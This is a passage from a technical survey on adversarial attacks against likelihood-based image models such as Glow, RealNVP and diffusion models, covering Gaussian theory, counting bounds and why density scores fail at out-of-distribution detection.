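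Whether the Gaussian becomes more vulnerable depends on the unit, though. The worst-case drop in log-density grows by a factor of 32 in nats but shrinks by a factor of 48 in bits per dimension. In standard deviations of the clean scores, it hardly changes, going from 1.75 to 1.43. A detector that flags low densities would therefore detect the attack about equally well in both cases.

The norm also matters. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the worst attack lowers the log-density by an average of 0.085 nats (0.12 bits) per coordinate, whatever the number of dimensions. An ℓ2 budget of 1 spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates allows a change of only 0.018 in each. Anyone who compares small and large images at a fixed ε therefore has to say which norm they used, because only a fixed ℓ∞ budget keeps the allowed change per pixel constant.

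### What adversarial training does to a Gaussian

In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the data and then fits the model to the attacked data. Pope and colleagues analysed this for a round Gaussian in n dimensions. Each point moves outwards by ε, so the fitted mean stays where it was and the fitted variance grows by a factor 1 + α. If $\bar{r}$ is the average distance of a sample from the mean, then

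$$\alpha = \frac{\epsilon\,(2\bar{r} + \epsilon)}{n}$$

Both $\bar{r}$ and ε are in units of σ, and $\bar{r}$ is 3.08 for n = 10. The retrained model's sensitivity falls by the same factor 1 + α. Clean data pay for this with an average loss of

$$\frac{n}{2}\Big[\log(1+\alpha) + \frac{1}{1+\alpha} - 1\Big]$$

For n = 10, ε = 1 and σ = 1, one round multiplies the variance by 1.72. It lowers the average log-likelihood of clean data by 0.6 nats and cuts the average sensitivity from 3.6 nats to 2.1. The average log-likelihood of attacked points rises from 3.6 nats below the original clean average to 2.7 below it.

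But the true density still falls by 3.6 nats under the attack. The original model's density fell by exactly this much, while the defended model's falls by 1.5 nats less, an excess drop of −1.5. The defended model also assigns more density than the original to any point farther than 3.6 from the mean, which is where foreign inputs would be. The defence doesn't help a detector either, since both models rank all points by their distance from the mean.

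Pope and colleagues then repeat the procedure. After m rounds the variance is (1 + α)^m, and they prove that enough rounds will push the fall below any chosen limit with any chosen probability less than one. In the ten-dimensional example, their theorem guarantees a fall below 1 nat for 95% of points after four rounds, though three would be enough. Four rounds lower the log-likelihood on clean data by 6.4 nats, and each later round lowers it by nearly 2.7 more. The procedure achieves robustness by flattening the density, as a uniform model does.

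The formula for m rounds, in which the variance grows by the same factor each time, holds only if the trainer draws fresh data from the model fitted in the previous round and scales the budget with that model's σ. Adversarial training normally attacks the original data in every round, with a fixed budget. The best attack on a spherical Gaussian points away from the mean whatever the model's variance is, so the second round produces the same attacked data as the first, and the variance stays at 1.72. If the trainer draws from the fitted model but keeps the budget at 1, the second round gives a variance of 2.63 instead of the formula's 2.95.

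For a fixed data set and a fixed budget, training therefore stops after one round, with a sensitivity of 2.1 nats, because the model is already the best spherical Gaussian for the attacked data. A wider Gaussian is always less sensitive and fits worse, which is the trade-off that Pope and colleagues plot for up to ten rounds, but ordinary adversarial training would not keep widening the Gaussian after the first round.

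#### One perturbation for all inputs

A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker adds to every input. The term that depends on each point's offset from the mean averages to zero over the data, so the average drop in log-density is ½ δᵀK⁻¹δ. The attacker again does the most damage along the narrowest axis. In the two-dimensional example, this lowers log-density by 4.5 nats on average, compared with about 6.9 for attacks tailored to each point. For a unit Gaussian with a budget of 1, the average drop is 0.5 nats in any number of dimensions, the same as for a random direction.

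Pope and colleagues show that adversarial training fails against this attack. Adding the same δ to all the data shifts their mean but doesn't change their covariance. Refitting the model therefore shifts it without widening it, and the same perturbation is just as effective against the new model.

This argument also assumes fresh data from the refitted model. If users keep submitting the original data, adding δ now moves them towards the new mean and raises their average log-density by 4.5 nats, while subtracting it lowers the average by 13.5. A trainer who expects both shifts can add δ to half of the data and subtract it from the other half. This leaves the mean unchanged and increases the narrow variance from 0.01 to 0.10, which reduces the effect of the universal attack from 4.5 nats to 0.45 but lowers the average log-density of clean data by 0.70 nats. The failure therefore comes from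 retraining on one shift at a time, which a defender can avoid.

### A floor that no model can avoid

Unlike the Gaussian results, the next bound does not depend on the shape of the density. It can be proved by counting alone, and it does not come from any of the papers discussed here.

Suppose an image has D values, each a whole number, and the attacker may change every value by up to ε whole grey levels. Each value then has 2ε + 1 options, so there are (2ε + 1)^D images within the budget, ignoring the limits at 0 and 255. A model's probabilities for these images add up to at most one. The least probable of them therefore has a probability of at most (2ε + 1)^−D, and its score satisfies

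$$\text{bits per dimension} \ge \log_2(2\epsilon + 1)$$

At ε = 8 this lower bound is log₂ 17 = 4.09 bits per dimension. No model of 8-bit images, even a perfect one, can keep its worst-case score below that. If a clean photograph scores 3.4, an attack can raise its score by at least 0.69 bits per dimension, or about 2,100 bits for a CIFAR-10 image. Pope and colleagues' adversarially trained Glow averages 5.8 on CIFAR-10 images attacked at this budget, which is 1.7 above the bound.

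The same floor applies to random noise. If someone adds to each value a whole number drawn uniformly from −8 to 8, no compression scheme can store the result in fewer than log₂ 17 (about 4.09) bits per value on average, because the noise alone has 17 equally likely values. So a model whose score rises from 3.4 to 4.1 under random noise may be doing as well as any model could.

The floor is useful only for large budgets. At ε = 4, it is 3.17, which is below Glow's average score on clean images, so it doesn't rule anything out. The floor is also lower for images with many values near black or white, because clipping leaves those values fewer options. For a completely black image at ε = 8, each value has nine options and the floor is 3.17. The bound doesn't show how to find the bad image, but a gradient attack can usually find it easily on images of this size.

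### Densities depend on how the data are coded

An even more basic problem is that a density depends on how the data are encoded as well as on the data themselves. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that this undermines likelihood-based detection even when the model is exactly right. Applying an invertible function f to a photograph's pixel values preserves their information, so it should not affect whether the scene counts as unusual. But by the same change-of-variables formula that flows use, the density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together.

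For one-dimensional data, f can be the cumulative distribution function, which replaces each value with the share of the data below it. The new values are uniform between 0 and 1, so every point has density 1. The same construction works in any number of dimensions if f transforms the coordinates in turn, each conditional on the earlier ones. After this transformation, a perfect model gives every input the same score, so no perturbation that stays within the data's range can lower it.

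Le Lan and Dinh go further and prove that, for any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible coding in which the density at each point is exactly s(x). They construct it by stretching and squeezing a single coordinate. Such a coding could reverse the ranking of regular and unusual inputs. Even if the overall distribution must stay the same, in two or more dimensions a local twist can swap the densities of any two chosen points.

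They also give an example with pixel colours. Almost all pixels are shades of black, spread evenly over a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 colour values. About one in a thousand is white, and all the white pixels lie in a cube of volume 1. The white pixels are a thousand times rarer but a thousand times more concentrated, so they have the same density as the black ones. One pixel in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, with a tenth of that density. A detector based on density flags the dark grey pixels and accepts the white ones, which are the ones a person would notice.

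This may matter little for attacks, because in practice the pixel format is fixed, and Le Lan and Dinh concede that hardly anyone designs features to mislead density-based methods. One can also reject their principle on the grounds that pixel values are not an arbitrary coding. Small changes in them are roughly the changes people can't see, and a user may want a detector that reflects this. Le Lan and Dinh would reply that this is prior knowledge, which the user should build in explicitly.

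Their argument does, however, separate the excess drop from sensitivity. They note that the *ratio* of two densities stays the same under any invertible coding, because both densities pick up the same factor. The excess drop can be written with such ratios:

$$\text{excess drop} = \log\frac{p(x)}{p^*(x)} - \log\frac{p(x+\delta)}{p^*(x+\delta)}$$

For a given pair of inputs, the excess drop is therefore the same in every coding, but the sensitivity can take any value. The coding does change which inputs are within the budget. Dividing the narrow coordinate of the two-dimensional Gaussian by its standard deviation of 0.1 makes the Gaussian round. An attack that starts at the mean with a budget of 0.3 in the new coordinates can then lower the log-density by only 0.045 nats, compared with 4.5 before. To repeat the old attack, the attacker would need a budget of 3.

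For detectors, Le Lan and Dinh recommend the same kind of ratio, with a background density for the distribution of unusual inputs in the denominator. Someone has to supply that background, and plain density scoring amounts to assuming that it is uniform. Their proofs cover only continuous data. Relabelling discrete images does not change their probabilities, so this objection does not apply to the counting bound. They point out, however, that choices such as how to split text into tokens can cause similar problems for discrete data.

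### Flows trained on data from known distributions

Several studies have trained flows on data drawn from a known density, but most did not compare the model's density with the true one.

Reyes-González and Torre (2022), in *Testing the boundaries*, trained three kinds of flow on mixtures of Gaussians and on correlated Gaussians with 4 to 100 dimensions. Two of them, RealNVP and the masked autoregressive flow (MAF), transform each value by scaling and shifting it. The third uses a spline, a flexible curve made of several pieces. On the mixtures, the spline flow did well at every number of dimensions tested, while the other two did well up to 16 dimensions and then steadily lost accuracy. On the correlated Gaussians, RealNVP's accuracy began to fall noticeably above 8 dimensions, and MAF's fell more slowly, starting above 16.

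*Comparative Study of Coupling and Autoregressive Flows through Robust Statistical Tests* (Coccaro, Letizia and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to four flows and 400 dimensions. The autoregressive spline flow again did best. A spline flow built from coupling layers, which transform some of the coordinates using the others, was slow to train and became unstable in high dimensions. These two flows use the same kind of curve but behaved very differently, so size alone does not reliably predict failure.

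Both studies scored the flows by comparing samples from the model with samples from the true distribution. Reyes-González and Torre knew the true density but chose not to use it, because it is unknown for real measurements. Comparing samples makes sense for physicists who want a good simulator, but it is little help with attacks, because an attacker looks for places where samples almost never fall. The model's log-density can be wrong there by hundreds of nats and the model can still pass a test on samples.

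#### Where flows get the shape wrong

Theory predicts some of these errors. A map is Lipschitz if it never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor. In *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019) proved that such a map cannot turn a light-tailed distribution, such as a Gaussian, into a heavy-tailed one, in which extreme values are much more common. They argue that RealNVP, MAF and Glow, as originally implemented, all have this limitation.

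They also tested it on a heavy-tailed target. Their tail coefficient, which is higher for heavier tails, was 0.81 for the target but 0.15 for both the noise RealNVP started from and the distribution it learned. By their results, a coefficient of 0.81 implies infinite variance, so the flow missed a basic property of the data.

A wrong tail produces a large excess drop. Suppose the true distribution is Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, and the model has the tail of a unit Gaussian. Moving a point from 5 to 10 lowers the true log-density by 2.6 nats and the model's by 37.5, so the excess drop is 34.9. Jaini and colleagues avoid this by starting from noise whose tails the model can adjust during training, while *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) uses transformations that can stretch without limit. But pixel values cannot exceed 255, so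 image distributions have no tails in this strict sense, and we can infer little from these results about an attack of 8 grey levels on a photograph.

Gaps between clusters cause the opposite error. *Density Deconvolution with Normalizing Flows* (2020) mentions that flows have trouble fitting mixtures of Gaussians whose components are far apart. A smooth invertible map can't split a single cloud of noise into separate pieces, so some density must remain in a bridge between the clusters. An input on the bridge gets a higher score than it should, which helps an attacker who wants to raise the likelihood of foreign data.

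#### Comparing model and true densities directly

In his master's thesis, *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior*, de Bruin (2024) directly compared a model's log-density with the true one. He trained a plain flow with coupling layers on Gaussians with 10 to 100 dimensions and correlated coordinates, then evaluated both log-densities on almost 300 test distributions, with a million samples each. The two nearly agreed on new data from the training distribution. The gap between them also stayed roughly constant when he shrank or widened the test data around the mean.

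The model's log-densities stopped matching the true ones when he shifted the data. In 20 dimensions, after a shift of 0.25, the model's values were so much too high that the two sets no longer overlapped. He then added noise to weaken the correlations slightly and moved the mean a little. With the threshold set to accept 97.5% of the training data, using the true density rejected 38% of these inputs in 50 dimensions, while using the model's density rejected 2%. He also tried data with an entirely different mean and covariance. Using the true density rejected about 98% of these inputs, but in 100 dimensions the model scored them slightly higher than its training data.

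In all these cases the excess drop was negative, so the flow was less sensitive than it should have been. This is compatible with the huge falls that attacks produce on deep flows, because a flow can underestimate most falls and still vastly overestimate a few. De Bruin moved whole distributions in directions chosen without looking at the model, while an attacker searches for the model's worst direction.

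De Bruin suspects that the coupling layers replace unfamiliar patterns with ones they learned in training, a hypothesis from earlier work on images that he did not test separately. A simpler explanation may be that the flow makes the narrow axes of the correlated Gaussians slightly too wide. It would then fit clean data almost as well, but its density would fall far too little when the data move in those directions. Comparing the fitted and true variances along each axis would help decide between the two explanations. His results show only that this error can occur with simple data and architectures, and he leaves higher dimensions and more elaborate flows to later work.

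None of these studies ran the most informative experiment, which is to train a flow on a known distribution and then search for the perturbation with the largest excess drop. This would take very little computation on a correlated Gaussian in 100 dimensions, and the formula at the start already gives the answer for the true density.

The same experiment is possible with data that look more like images. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) studies the best possible classifiers under attack using mixtures of factor analyzers, which are mixtures of Gaussians that each vary mainly along a few directions. When fitted to MNIST, these mixtures generate realistic digits, and their log-likelihood is still quick to compute. One could therefore treat such a mixture as the true distribution, draw as many digits as needed and train a deep density model on them. This would avoid the estimation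 needed for the generated digits in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*.

Synthetic digits lack any features of real digits that the mixture failed to capture. Here too, the true fall from adding grain to a digit depends mostly on the variance of the pixel noise, which comes from fitting the mixture. Halving this variance roughly doubles the true fall, which could change the excess drop for the same deep model under the same attack from positive to negative.

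## What likelihood rewards when nobody is attacking

The excess drop cannot be calculated for photographs, but a cruder check is to train a model on one set of images and compare the likelihoods it gives that set and a very different one. The second set often gets the higher likelihood, even though nobody has tampered with it.

### House numbers score higher than photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a small version of Glow on CIFAR-10. Unseen CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, where lower means more probable. SVHN, a set of colour images of house numbers at the same size, averaged 2.39. The average log-likelihood of a house number was therefore about 3,300 bits higher than that of a CIFAR-10 image. Histograms showed that the whole distribution of SVHN scores had shifted, so the result wasn't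 due to a few outliers. Another Glow, trained on small greyscale pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST), averaged 2.96 on FashionMNIST test images and 1.83 on MNIST digits.

SVHN also received higher likelihoods than the training data under Glows trained on CelebA and ImageNet, and under an autoregressive model and a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. However, a Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. SVHN scored higher than the training data throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glows made almost no difference.

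Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, found the same problem independently. When they used the likelihood from their Glow model to detect SVHN house numbers among CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 0.075, far worse than guessing. Treating high likelihoods as suspicious instead would catch the house numbers but miss random noise.

*The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) reports a distribution mismatch in SVHN. That mismatch can't be the main cause of the high likelihoods here, because MNIST digits and single-coloured images also receive likelihoods that are too high. Single-coloured images scored 0.589 under the CIFAR-10 Glow.

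### Why simple images score high

Nalisnick and colleagues split the flow's log-likelihood into a noise-space density term and a volume term. SVHN's house-number images had a slightly lower density term, but their larger volume term more than made up for it. The researchers then built a Glow model whose volume term is the same for every image, and SVHN images still had the higher likelihood.

For this constant-volume model they offer an explanation based on contrast. If two data sets have the same mean x₀, then to second order

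$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

where q is the foreign distribution, p* the training distribution, and Σ a covariance matrix. In the constant-volume Glow the curvature term is negative whatever the trained weights are, so the data set with less variance gets the higher likelihood. SVHN has less variance than CIFAR-10 in all three colour channels (49.6 against 61.9 in the first, summed over pixels) and nearly the same mean. This also explains why the preference runs in one direction only. As a test, they moved pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both data sets rose. The expansion is only accurate near x₀, though, and few images are near the mean image.

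Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue instead that likelihood depends heavily on image complexity. They scored twelve data sets and measured each image's complexity by its size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96. Sorting images by PNG file size, without a model, gave an AUROC of 0.077 for SVHN, almost the same as the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood. The gap was larger on traffic signs, where file size gave 0.356 and the likelihood gave 0.609, so the model learns something that file size does not capture.

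They also ran a controlled experiment, averaging random noise over larger and larger blocks. The likelihood rose at every step. But averaging reduces contrast as well as complexity. Over a full 32 × 32 block, it cuts the standard deviation of the values from 74 grey levels to about 2, so the contrast explanation predicts the same result.

Two of their other data sets distinguish between the explanations better, although they don't use them for this purpose. One consists of random noise, and the other of images that are each a single random colour. Individual pixel values have the same uniform distribution in both sets, and therefore the same variance. Yet the plain images had the highest likelihoods of all twelve sets and the noise had the lowest. The variance of individual pixels can't explain this difference, so it must come from how pixels relate to each other.

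Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, show how a flow comes to reward such relations. A coupling layer leaves some of the pixels unchanged and uses them to transform the rest:

$$y = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big) \odot \exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big)$$

Here −t acts as a prediction of the pixels the layer changes, and exp(s) magnifies the prediction error. The volume term is the sum of the s values, so training favours large ones. But magnifying a large error moves the result far from the centre of the noise distribution, which lowers the likelihood. A large s therefore raises the likelihood only where the layer's predictions are accurate, as in flat areas of one colour.

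Predicting a pixel from its neighbours works on almost any picture. A small RealNVP trained on images of clothes predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits well, although it had never seen a digit. Kirichenko and colleagues then made the layers predict the bottom half of an image from the top half and vice versa. The first layer predicted poorly, but the second and third were almost perfect, even on digits. No network trained on clothes could predict half a digit from the other half alone, so Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the first layer encodes information about one half in the other, and the next layer uses it.

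Flows can tell the data sets apart when researchers explicitly train them to give one set a high likelihood and another a low one. Ordinary training only rewards high likelihoods on the training set, and the architecture largely determines the likelihoods of other data. Narrowing the networks inside the coupling layers made a flow trained on images of clothes better at detecting digits.

These findings are consistent, because PNG also predicts each pixel from its neighbours and stores the errors. A flow that relies on local prediction should therefore give high likelihoods to images that PNG compresses well. Lower contrast should also raise the likelihood, because it makes prediction errors smaller.

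### High density without much probability

Models may be correct to assign high likelihood to plain images. As the Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions showed, density can be highest where almost no samples fall. Choi and colleagues make the same point with a unit Gaussian in 784 dimensions. The log-density at its mean is 392 nats above that of an average sample, or about 20 standard deviations of the samples' log-density. But the chance that a sample falls within half the usual distance of the mean is less than 10^−108, because that region has a tiny volume.

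The same holds for single-coloured images, of which there are only 256³, or about 16.8 million. If each scores 0.589 bits per dimension under Glow, then each is about 8,800 bits more probable than an average CIFAR-10 photograph. But all of them together have a probability of only about 2^−1785, so Glow would practically never generate one.

A perfect model could rank them the same way. Suppose one in 10^300 real photographs were a single solid colour, with every colour equally likely. Each of these images would have a true score of 0.33 bits per dimension, far better than a typical photograph's. These results show that raw likelihood is a poor detector, but they do not prove that the model's density is wrong.

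A detector that flags unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones works for some datasets but not others. Serrà and colleagues tested this by measuring how far an image's log-likelihood is from the training average. With Glow, the AUROC rose to 0.845 for SVHN but fell to 0.458 for CelebA, because faces had likelihoods close to those of CIFAR-10 images. Choi and colleagues used the noise space instead. In theory, Glow should map CIFAR-10 images to points about 55.4 from the origin, but the average distances for SVHN, CelebA and even CIFAR-10 itself were all between 42 and 54. Detecting foreign images by how far they were from the expected distance gave AUROCs of 0.744 for SVHN and 0.229 for CelebA.

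### Cartoons, blur and sketches

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the most probable images under diffusion models. An ordinary sampler starts from noise and removes it step by step, often adding a little fresh noise each time. Theirs does the same until a chosen noise level t, then adds no more noise and follows

$$\frac{dy}{ds} = f(s)\,y - g^2(s)\,\nabla_y \log p_s(y)$$

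down to noise level zero. This resembles the probability-flow ODE, but the gradient term has twice the weight, so the path climbs more steeply towards high density. If the data were Gaussian, it would end at the most probable clean image given the noisy one at level t. For real images it is only an approximation. They compared its results on CIFAR-10 with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and no ordinary sample was more probable.

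The images it finds depend on when it stops adding fresh noise. Stopping early, while the image is still mostly noise, produces blank pictures. Stopping at moderate noise levels produces cartoon-like drawings, and stopping late produces blurred photographs. This happened with models of faces and churches at 256 × 256 pixels and of ImageNet at 64 × 64, although none of the training sets contained cartoons. Simple images evidently still receive higher likelihoods at resolutions well above CIFAR-10's.

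Karczewski and colleagues also blurred real photographs from FFHQ-256, a set of faces. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images, 192 at each of seven blur strengths from none to extreme, the model's likelihood estimates had a correlation of 97% with information content, measured by compressed file size. Because blur changes both quantities, the correlation among sharp photographs alone could be much weaker. The same caution applies to the correlations of Serrà and colleagues, who pooled data sets as different as noise and plain colours.

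Sketches are another case of simple images that get high likelihoods. In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) measured NLL with DenseFlow, a flow with state-of-the-art likelihoods on ImageNet. ImageNet photographs averaged 3.4, artistic renditions of similar objects 2.5, and sketches only 1.2, even though renditions and sketches are rare in the training data. They also found that a diffusion model's NLL on 2,000 ImageNet photographs correlated poorly with two measures of how isolated each photograph is in a classifier's feature space.

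### Correcting the score

Serrà and colleagues propose subtracting an image's complexity from its NLL:

$$S(x) = \text{NLL}(x) - L(x)$$

Both terms are in bits per dimension, and L is the compressed size. A high S means a general-purpose compressor compresses the image well compared with the trained model, which suggests the image comes from outside the training distribution. S is a likelihood ratio of the kind Le Lan and Dinh recommend, with the compressor as the background model.

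Choi and colleagues instead train five models and compute the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), the mean of the five log-likelihoods minus their variance. The variance term penalizes inputs on which the models disagree. The table shows AUROCs for Glow models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Score | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL (Serrà and colleagues) | 0.083 | 0.621 | 0.582 |
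| Distance from average log-likelihood (same paper) | 0.845 | 0.458 | 0.576 |
| NLL minus compressed size (same paper) | 0.950 | 0.863 | 0.736 |
| NLL (Choi and colleagues) | 0.075 | 0.756 | – |
| WAIC, five models (same paper) | 1.000 | 0.997 | – |

CIFAR-100 contains the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but in a hundred other classes, some of them closely related. The AUROC of 0.736 with Glow partly reflects the difference between images the model has trained on and images it hasn't, because Serrà and colleagues compared images from other datasets with CIFAR-10's *training* images. By that measure, even unseen CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 0.618. With an autoregressive model in place of Glow, CIFAR-100 reached only 0.535.

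Serrà and colleagues call their score parameter-free, but its performance can depend heavily on the choice of compressor. For a Glow trained on clothes, the AUROC for digits was 0.997 with one compressor and 0.493 with another. SVHN detection also improved with model size, from 0.765 with their smallest Glow to 0.950 with their largest.

WAIC's inventors cannot fully explain why it works as well as it does. They expected it to fail on SVHN because, on a simple Gaussian, it behaves like the likelihood and is highest at the origin. They suggest that it works because the likelihoods of foreign images vary more from one trained model to the next. The balance between its two terms, a mean and a variance, also depends on the unit, because changing from nats to bits multiplies the mean by 1.44 and the variance by 2.08. On CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down, WAIC did no better than guessing,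 with an AUROC of 0.504, whereas a classifier-based detector reached 0.842. Turning a photograph upside down hardly changes how neighbouring pixels relate, so a model that relies on these relations has little basis for detecting the change.

Other methods also improved SVHN detection. Ren and colleagues divided the model's likelihood by that of a second, background density model trained on randomly altered images. Serrà and colleagues list this method's AUROC as 0.912, while *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) lists 0.930 and reports that all three versions of its own method did better. These results date from 2018 to 2020, so they are weak evidence about the best detectors of 2025 and 2026. Scoring well on SVHN is also a modest achievement, since a detector that only flags small PNG files would score 0.923.

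### What an attacker could do with this

An attacker who wants an out-of-distribution image to pass a likelihood threshold may not need gradients. Blurring the image or reducing its contrast would probably raise its likelihood, and stopping once the likelihood looks typical would also defeat a detector that flags unusually high values. This fits the single-coloured pictures that Arvinte and colleagues found when they attacked a diffusion model without tightly limiting the perturbation.

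However, none of these experiments measures how far the score can move within a small budget, such as 8 grey levels. They compare averages over whole data sets or change images by far more than that. The rankings are not enough to infer sensitivity either, because models that rank all images the same way can still differ in sensitivity. Measuring the worst case requires attacking each image.

Choi and colleagues did test attacked images. They used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single signed gradient step, to make VAEs give high likelihoods to foreign inputs. Detection by likelihood failed completely, with AUROCs of 0 for a model of digits and 0.001 for a model of clothes, while WAIC detected every attacked input. But they describe this as an attack on the likelihood. An attacker who knows about WAIC would follow its gradient instead, raising the mean of the five log-likelihoods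 while keeping them close together. This is no harder to set up than PGD on one model, though it takes about five times the computation.

Compressors have no useful gradients, so an attacker targeting the compression-based score could replace the compressor with a differentiable imitation or use a gradient-free search. Simplifying the image is not enough by itself, because that lowers both the NLL and the compressed size. The attacker has to find patterns that the density model predicts well but the compressor compresses poorly. Serrà and colleagues tested their score only on unaltered data sets and synthetic images, so their results don't show how easy such patterns are to find.

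## Attacks on normalizing flows

Pope and colleagues measured the worst case by running PGD on each test image. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and LSUN bedrooms, and RealNVP on CelebA faces and LSUN bedrooms. Their budget ε is in grey levels per colour value. Against Glow, the likelihood-lowering attacks ran for 32 steps on each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 40 steps on each of 1,200 bedroom images. The table gives the average NLL in bits per dimension.

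| ε | CIFAR-10, standard | adversarial | hybrid | Bedrooms, standard | adversarial | hybrid | Counting bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 | – |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 2.0 × 10^6 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 27.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| 16 | – | – | – | 35.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
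| 32 | – | – | – | 36.4 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 6.0 |

The standard models were trained on clean images, the adversarial models on attacked images, and the hybrid models on both. The last column gives the score that the worst image within the budget must reach under any model.

### How far the likelihood falls

A change of one grey level, which people can't see, raised the standard model's average on CIFAR-10 from 3.4 to 6.3 bits per dimension. A change of two grey levels raised it to 14, far worse than the uniform model's 8.

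Random changes raise bits per dimension much less than an attack of the same size. In *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Li and Kluger (2022) randomly moved every value in CIFAR-10 images up or down by one grey level. For two flows, DenseFlow and Flow++, the average rose from 2.98 to 4.02 bits per dimension and from 3.09 to 4.08, respectively. The attack on Glow caused an increase of 2.9 bits per dimension, nearly three times as much, though Glow is a different model.

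On bedroom images, doubling the perturbation budget from 2 to 4 and again to 8 roughly doubled the rise each time. On CIFAR-10, the same two doublings multiplied the rise by 30 and then by about 6,000. For a Gaussian, doubling the budget can at most quadruple the fall in log-density, far less than the increases on CIFAR-10. Either the network's many layers of scaling amplify larger perturbations, or the computation becomes numerically unstable.

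The mean of 2.0 × 10^6 at ε = 8 is a poor guide to a typical photograph. The frog image that scored 150 under attack had started at 1.6. Pope and colleagues report that at ε = 8 and above, scores varied between evaluations and reached as high as 10^16. One image with that score would have pushed the mean to at least 10^12, so the mean probably depends heavily on the run. The variation was negligible for smaller budgets, so the results at ε = 1 and 2 are better evidence of fragility.

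RealNVP faced only ε = 8, but with different numbers of steps:

| Images | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 50 steps | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.9 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 24.9 | 5.8 |
| Bedrooms | 2.7 | 10.9 | 14.4 | 19.8 | 4.8 |

The attack was still making progress after 50 steps, so we can't tell from these figures which flow is more fragile. Glow reached 27.0 on bedrooms after 40 steps, but RealNVP might also reach that value with more than 50. Uniform noise did far less damage, and no model could have avoided some of it.

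### Raising the likelihood of noise

For the opposite attack, Pope and colleagues started from images of random values between 0 and 255 and ran 100 steps. They give examples but no averages. At ε = 8, one noise image reached 4.2 bits per dimension, which they call on par with real data. That is 0.8 worse than the average photograph, but far better than 6.3, the average for photographs after an attack of one grey level. A detector with a threshold of 5 would accept this noise image and reject attacked photographs that score near 6.3.

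A counting argument, which is not in their paper, limits this attack too. A model can give a score of s or better to at most 2^(sD) images, because their probabilities can't add up to more than one. Each of these images is within 8 grey levels of at most 17^D others. For most of the 256^D possible noise images to have such a neighbour, s has to satisfy

$$s \ge 8 - \log_2 17 \approx 3.91$$

up to a negligible amount. So even against the worst possible model, an attacker with this budget could not bring typical noise images below 3.91. Glow's 4.2 is close to that limit, which suggests that it hardly resists the attack at all, although this is only one example.

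### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training at ε = 8, with ten attack steps per image, made Glow far more stable, but its clean average on CIFAR-10 rose to 4.7, no better than the 4.70 that van den Oord and colleagues list for a multivariate Gaussian. A hybrid model, trained on batches that were half clean and half attacked, scored 3.6 on clean images. Under attack at ε = 8 it scored 5.9, compared with 5.8 for the adversarially trained model.

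Fitting both kinds of image costs very little in principle. Imagine a model that draws half its images from standard Glow and the other half from Glow with random whole-number noise of up to ε added to every value. Its probability for a clean image is at least half of Glow's, so it loses at most one bit per image. Any attacked image x + δ could also have come from x through exactly the noise δ, which has probability (2ε + 1)^−D. An attack can therefore raise the score above Glow's clean score by at most

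$$\log_2(2\epsilon+1) + \frac{1}{D}$$

At ε = 2, that is 2.3 bits per dimension, compared with a rise of 10.6 for standard Glow. Nobody could compute this hypothetical model's likelihood, because it sums over every possible noise pattern. Still, a model can in principle fit clean photographs well without its likelihood falling so steeply under attack. A single round Gaussian can't do this, because it has only one width to adjust.

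Hybrid training worsened the likelihood by 0.2 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, or about 600 bits per image, and by 0.5 on bedrooms. Mixing in 1% of a uniform model would have brought the score down from two million to 8 with almost no loss of likelihood, so the benefit to weigh against those 600 bits is the further improvement from 8 to 5.9. On bedrooms, the adversarial model stayed 1.4 to 1.7 above the counting bound for budgets from 8 to 32, although it was trained only at 8. The hybrid model scored 8.1 at ε = 32, slightly worse than the uniform model.

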